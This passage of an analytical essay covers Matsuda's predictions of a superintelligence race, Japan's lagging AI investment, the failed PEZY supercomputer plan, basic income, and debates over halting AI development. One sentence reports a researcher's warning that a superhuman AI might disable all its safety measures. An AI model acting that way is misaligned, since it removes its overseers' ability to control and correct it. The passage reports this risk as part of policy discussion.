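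Inoue's slides for a Japanese ministry, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the Society of 2050"), use a payment of 70,000 yen a month per person as an example. For Japan's roughly 123 million people, that comes to about 100 trillion yen a year, or around a sixth of the country's present output. This is a huge sum today, but a fast-growing automated economy could easily afford it. According to the slides, businesses might also want the payment, because if machines produce more while households earn less, companies won't be able to sell what they make, which could cause a deflationary slump.

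Fuji thought a basic income would be very difficult to introduce in Japan, because the belief that people who don't work shouldn't eat is deeply held. Inoue replies in the slides that people have value simply by being alive, and that hobbies, housework, raising children or play can be the centre of a life. Voters may find this more persuasive once they have lost their own jobs. In 2021 Inoue thought the pandemic had advanced public understanding by ten years, but he was still making the case to the ministry afterwards.

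### The unnecessary class

On the same 2017 panel, Matsuda relayed a darker part of Harari's prediction, in which the rich and the elite merge with superintelligence while robots replace the workers and soldiers that states used to need. Everyone else becomes politically and economically unnecessary, and the ruling class has to support them. Matsuda didn't say how likely he thought this was. In *The rise of the useless class*, Harari (2017) wrote that industrialisation created the working class and that AI would create an "unworking" one. He was referring to highly intelligent algorithms that aren't conscious, which fits Matsuda's point on the panel that AI without consciousness could still change the world.

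Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that needs both has to keep them reasonably content. Once robots do both jobs, it's unclear why the ruling class would "have to" support anyone. It might do so out of compassion or fear of a revolt, but robot soldiers would make a revolt less frightening. Inoue answered on the panel that people who lose their jobs would need something like a basic income. They would, but needing it doesn't give them the power to obtain it or to stop a later government from cutting it.

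Giving people a share of the machines might protect them better than an allowance. In *AIと社会の未来* ("AI and the Future of Society"), Susumu Hayashi (2017) of Kyoto University argued that the people who own AI take jobs, rather than AI itself. He expected highly skilled engineers to use several AIs as apprentices and take over the work of less skilled people. He called for antitrust rules for labour and a redistribution of productive capital. Redistribution runs into Matsuda's obstacle too, since the present owners would have to give something up, but it would be easier to achieve while the economy still depends on workers. If the third wave is as fast as Matsuda feared, workers will have little time to retrain and not much longer to change the law.

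## A Japan left behind, and whether AI can be stopped

A Japanese government could fund a basic income by taxing the machines' owners, as long as the owners or the machines were in Japan, but Matsuda feared that neither would be. At the WIRED conference in September 2015, he said that countries that reached the singularity would gain immense power and the rest would fall to the level of developing countries. Dentsu-ho quoted him as saying that if nothing changed, "Japan's defeat is certain". That year, he emphasized this danger more than unemployment or a takeover by machines.

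On the 2017 panel with Inoue and colleagues, Matsuda said that whichever nation monopolised the master algorithm of the cortex would dominate the world politically, economically and militarily. He thought the company behind it would probably be worth more than 100 trillion yen. Apple, which made most of its money from phones, was already worth about that much when Dentsu published the discussion, so his estimate seems low for a company whose technology could give a nation that much power.

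### The black ships

In his column for University Journal, Matsuda put the warning in historical context. In the ancient and medieval worlds, power came from owning material things. The industrial revolution made energy decisive about 250 years ago, and the countries that succeeded in it are rich today. He expected a second industrial revolution, this time in information, to separate rich countries from poor ones in the same way.

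He also warned in the column that a "black ship" was coming, by which he meant an economic crisis. The term refers to the American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry that arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports the next year. The comparison suits his fear about superintelligence better, because Perry needed only a few ships against a country that had nothing that could fight them.

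Japan's later industrialization counts against Matsuda's argument. The country bought foreign machines, hired foreign engineers, and by 1905 had won a war against Russia. Being late is a lasting disaster only if the leaders advance faster than others can copy them, or use their lead to stop others from catching up.

Inoue's growth model gives some support to the idea that leading countries might pull away. He told the panel that ordinary economies settle at growth of about 2% a year. If a fully automated country's growth climbed from 3% to about 9% over 35 years, it would end up a little over three times as rich as a country that started at the same level and kept growing at 2%. But the slower country would have doubled its income over the same period, so calling it a "developing country" is too strong, at least for the first few decades. Military power is different, because an army can lose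 simply by being weaker than its opponent.

Matsuda worried about a similar gap inside countries if only the rich could afford to merge with AI. In the second half of the panel with Inoue and colleagues, he called this unbearable and proposed that the government implant "basic intelligence" in newborns, like a vaccination, if their parents wanted it. A country that had missed the singularity would presumably have to buy these implants from abroad.

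### How far behind was Japan?

Dentsu-ho reported that Matsuda put research investment by the United States, Europe and Japan at 100:10:1. His column for University Journal instead compares large American companies, Western governments and Japan, and gives the ratio as 1000:100:1. He added there that the education ministry had applied for a larger budget, which would still leave Japan at 100 to 1. A tenfold rise in Japan's figure turns 1000:100:1 into 100:10:1, so the conference ratio is very probably an updated version of the column's. If so, the first two terms should be labelled large American companies and Western governments, not the United States and Europe.

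According to the column, American companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM were spending about 1 trillion yen a year on superintelligence, or roughly 8 billion dollars at the time. The ministry's request must have been a hundredth of that, 10 billion yen, although the column's English translation gives the figure as 100 billion.

The ratio compares company spending with a government budget and leaves out Japanese companies. In November 2015 Toyota announced a billion dollars over five years for AI and robotics research, though it put the institute in California. That is about 24 billion yen a year, more than twice what the ministry wanted. The trillion yen is also doubtful, since the American companies mostly wanted better search, advertising and speech recognition. Japan was clearly a long way behind, but the ratio is a poor measure of the gap.

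Japan's problems went beyond money. Inoue told the panel that Japan was producing fewer engineering papers while the United States and China produced more, and that Japanese adults ranked near the bottom of the major countries for intellectual curiosity. Matsuda, then 74, said he had taken up AI at 70 because new things are interesting. He told students puzzled by this that Japan would perish with their attitude.

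### A superintelligence for under 40 billion yen

In 2015 Matsuda responded to being outspent with a plan that needed much less money. He proposed hiring 10 to 30 "petit geniuses" for 15 years at 30 million yen a year each, or 4.5 billion yen for ten people and 13.5 billion for thirty. Another 25 billion yen would pay for a supercomputer from PEZY Computing, a start-up led by Motoaki Saito, who began his career as a radiologist, bringing the total to between 29.5 and 38.5 billion yen. By Matsuda's account, Google had spent 50 billion yen to get one genius, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind.

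The plan makes sense if the main obstacle is a missing idea. Matsuda thought somebody had to decipher the master algorithm, and a small group might do that as well as a large one. Saito would build the hardware, and young people would write the software.

Saito argued in his own talk at the WIRED conference, which Dentsu-ho also covered, that a nation's power would come to equal the capability of its supercomputers. He had a good record at the time. Matsuda told the audience that PEZY had built one machine in seven months and a second in four, and had taken the top three places in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by performance per watt. With enough funding, he said, the company could build an exascale machine by 2020. An exascale machine does 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, about 100 times the speed of Japan's K computer.

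Saito's longer-term claims were much wilder. Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015) described circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains in a volume of six litres. The fuller report of the same talk gave one brain in 800 cubic centimetres, which is about a billion times less dense. Perhaps the 7.3 billion figure allows for the greater speed of electronics. Either way, engineers who could pack in as many parts as a brain has would still need to know how to connect them.

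The budget was also small. OpenAI, then a small non-profit, paid its leading researcher Ilya Sutskever about 1.9 million dollars in 2016, about seven times what Matsuda was offering. Matsuda budgeted for only one supercomputer in 15 years. If computing power doubles every two years, as in the slower version of Moore's law, the same money would buy a machine 32 times faster after ten years.

Still, a clever team could plausibly compete with richer ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported training cost. But DeepSeek had well over a hundred researchers and thousands of chips from the American company Nvidia, and it built on others' published methods.

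### What became of the plan

Feldman (2017), in *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*, reported that authorities arrested Saito on 5 December 2017 for allegedly defrauding the government of 431 million yen in subsidies by padding expenses. At the time, PEZY's chips powered Gyoukou, the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world. Gyoukou ran at 19 petaflops (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second), about twice as fast as the K computer.

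In April 2018 the marine-science agency that housed Gyoukou ended the contract and ordered its removal, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges*. The Japan Science and Technology Agency also withdrew 6 billion yen of funding for a related chip technology and asked for the return of the 5.2 billion it had already paid. That July, while Saito was still on trial, a Tokyo court gave his colleague Daisuke Suzuki a suspended prison sentence over about 653 million yen in subsidies, The Japan Times (2018) reported.

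The company survived, but its chips came late. In 2017 it planned to release its third generation in 2018 and its fourth in 2020. PEZY Computing (2025) dates the third to 2020 and lists a fourth-generation chip, the PEZY-SC4s, for 2026. In summer 2025 the company could show only simulations of that chip, according to Chips and Cheese's *PEZY-SC4s at Hot Chips 2025*. Each chip should perform 24.6 trillion calculations a second, so an exascale machine would need about 41,000 of them, four times as many as Gyoukou had. In a June announcement, PEZY Computing (2025) said it would use its next supercomputer for medical AI. The models it named include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so much of the software running on the Japanese chips would be American or Chinese.

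Japan still had the world's fastest computer from 2020 to 2022. Fujitsu built the machine, Fugaku, with the research institute RIKEN for about 130 billion yen. In the less precise arithmetic that suits AI, it passed 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second in 2020, the year named in the PEZY plan. This was a fairly good test of the hardware half of Matsuda's plan. No singularity followed, which suggests he was right that the algorithm was the hard part.

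His suggestion that the singularity might start in Japan in the 2020s now looks very unlikely. In late 2026, American companies make the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies make the best ones that anyone can download. Japan has Sakana AI, though, which JST's *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025) called the fastest company in Japan to reach a billion-dollar valuation. Its "AI Scientist" automates machine-learning research from idea to written paper, which is close to the process Matsuda expected to set off the singularity. Another of its methods combines existing open models, so it depends on others releasing good ones.

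The state's main computing project relies on foreign technology too. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (May 2026) describes Fugaku's successor. According to insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025), it will be the first Japanese flagship machine to use graphics processors, the chips behind most modern AI, and Nvidia is leading that part of the design.

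Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, had recommended a more modest course at the 2015 conference. He thought Japan would struggle to overtake Google and Amazon where large collections of data were decisive, and saw better chances in AI that perceives and moves, for use in factories, on farms and on building sites. Japan can do well from such AI without inventing superintelligence, provided the countries that do invent it are willing to trade. Japan has not become a developing country so far, but Matsuda's warning hasn't really been tested, because no country yet has the superintelligence he warned about.

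### Why he would not want a halt

By 2017 a prominent Japanese researcher had called for a ban on AGI. Matsuda told the panel with Inoue and colleagues that this professor was not well enough informed, and that other countries, starting with the United States and China, would carry on if Japan stopped. He thought military rivalry and profit made AI unstoppable. An army that holds back may face a better-armed enemy, and a company may lose its customers. These are good reasons to expect that nobody will stop alone, but they don't rule out countries stopping together.

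Matsuda also had a reason not to want AI halted. In the 2014 paper, he expected fossil fuels and minerals to run out within decades, leaving only collapse or transformation through the singularity. Someone who believes this will accept risks from AI that would otherwise seem absurd, because stopping AI would mean giving up the only way to avoid collapse.

The premise is much less plausible now than it once was. Solar panels cost roughly 90% less than in 2010, China installs more of them than any other country, and its population has been shrinking since 2022. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Minerals are a harder problem, but using a metal doesn't destroy it, and cheap energy makes recycling easier.

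Matsuda dated the collapse of industrial civilisation to the end of this century. Even if he is right about resources, a halt of ten or twenty years would leave time to build superintelligence afterwards. His argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one.

### Halting and racing

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) demands a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the statement, and Yoshua Bengio was among the signatories.

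Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argued that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everybody. They proposed a treaty that would put powerful AI chips under international monitoring and allow military force, as a last resort, against data centres that violated it. If they are right, Matsuda is wrong to divide the world into winners and losers, because the winners would die too. Military rivals would then have a reason to sign a treaty, but only if they believed the argument. A government that put the chance of disaster at 5% and hoped to dominate the world might well go ahead.

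Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reasoned much as Matsuda had. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. But he expected the largest AI computing clusters to cost about a trillion dollars each by 2030, around 5,000 times what Matsuda had set aside for hardware. He also wanted the United States to work with its allies, and mentioned Japan because of its place in the chip supply chain. That would give Japan a share in the leading project without having to win the race itself, although it would depend on American goodwill.

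As of early December 2026, Matsuda's prediction has held. No treaty prohibits superintelligence, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop. Governments have mostly discussed oversight, outside testing and warnings about incidents, which would let development continue.

That doesn't mean a halt is impossible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they kept to the agreement. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Inspectors would find a giant data centre much more easily than a germ laboratory, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But as methods improve, people will need fewer chips to do the same work, so a halt will probably get harder to enforce.

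If thirty people and a 25-billion-yen computer were enough to build a superintelligence, as Matsuda's plan assumed, hundreds of governments and companies could afford one, too many to monitor under any treaty. At Aschenbrenner's prices, only a handful could afford one, so Matsuda's case that nobody can stop AI is weaker to the extent that his cheap project was unrealistic.

### Would a cheap project have been a safe one?

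Bostrom has long warned that races erode safety. He built a simple model of this with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is its capability minus *s*. The team with the most progress builds the AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

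Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by *Δ*. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and that is then its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It will therefore try to overtake whenever

*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With a lead (*Δ*) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the AI has a 20% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity doubles that chance to 40%.

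A Japanese team with a hundredth of the leaders' budget would not have changed this calculation while it was far behind. If it had nearly caught up, *Δ* would have shrunk and the leader would have had to take more risks. To win, the Japanese team would have had to be even more careless. Matsuda's talk of national defeat, and his dislike of an AI with Chinese or Christian values, would also tend to raise *e*. Aschenbrenner used the same logic to defend racing, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety. That may be true for the United States, but Japan was behind.

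Safety research need not cost much. Five more people on Matsuda's salary for 15 years would have added only 2.25 billion yen. But the plan relied on talent to make up for a lack of money, and in a team of ten, each person working on safety would use a tenth of that talent.

The people Matsuda was counting on knew about the danger. Dentsu-ho reported that Yuji Ichisugi, who was trying to build human-like AI by imitating the brain, warned at the same WIRED conference that an AI more intelligent than people might disable all its safety measures. Yamakawa, whose brain-based project Matsuda had praised as one of Japan's best chances of catching up, helped set up an AGI research group within the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence that year. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), published in the group's technical reports, presents a version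 of his proposal for living without control over AI.
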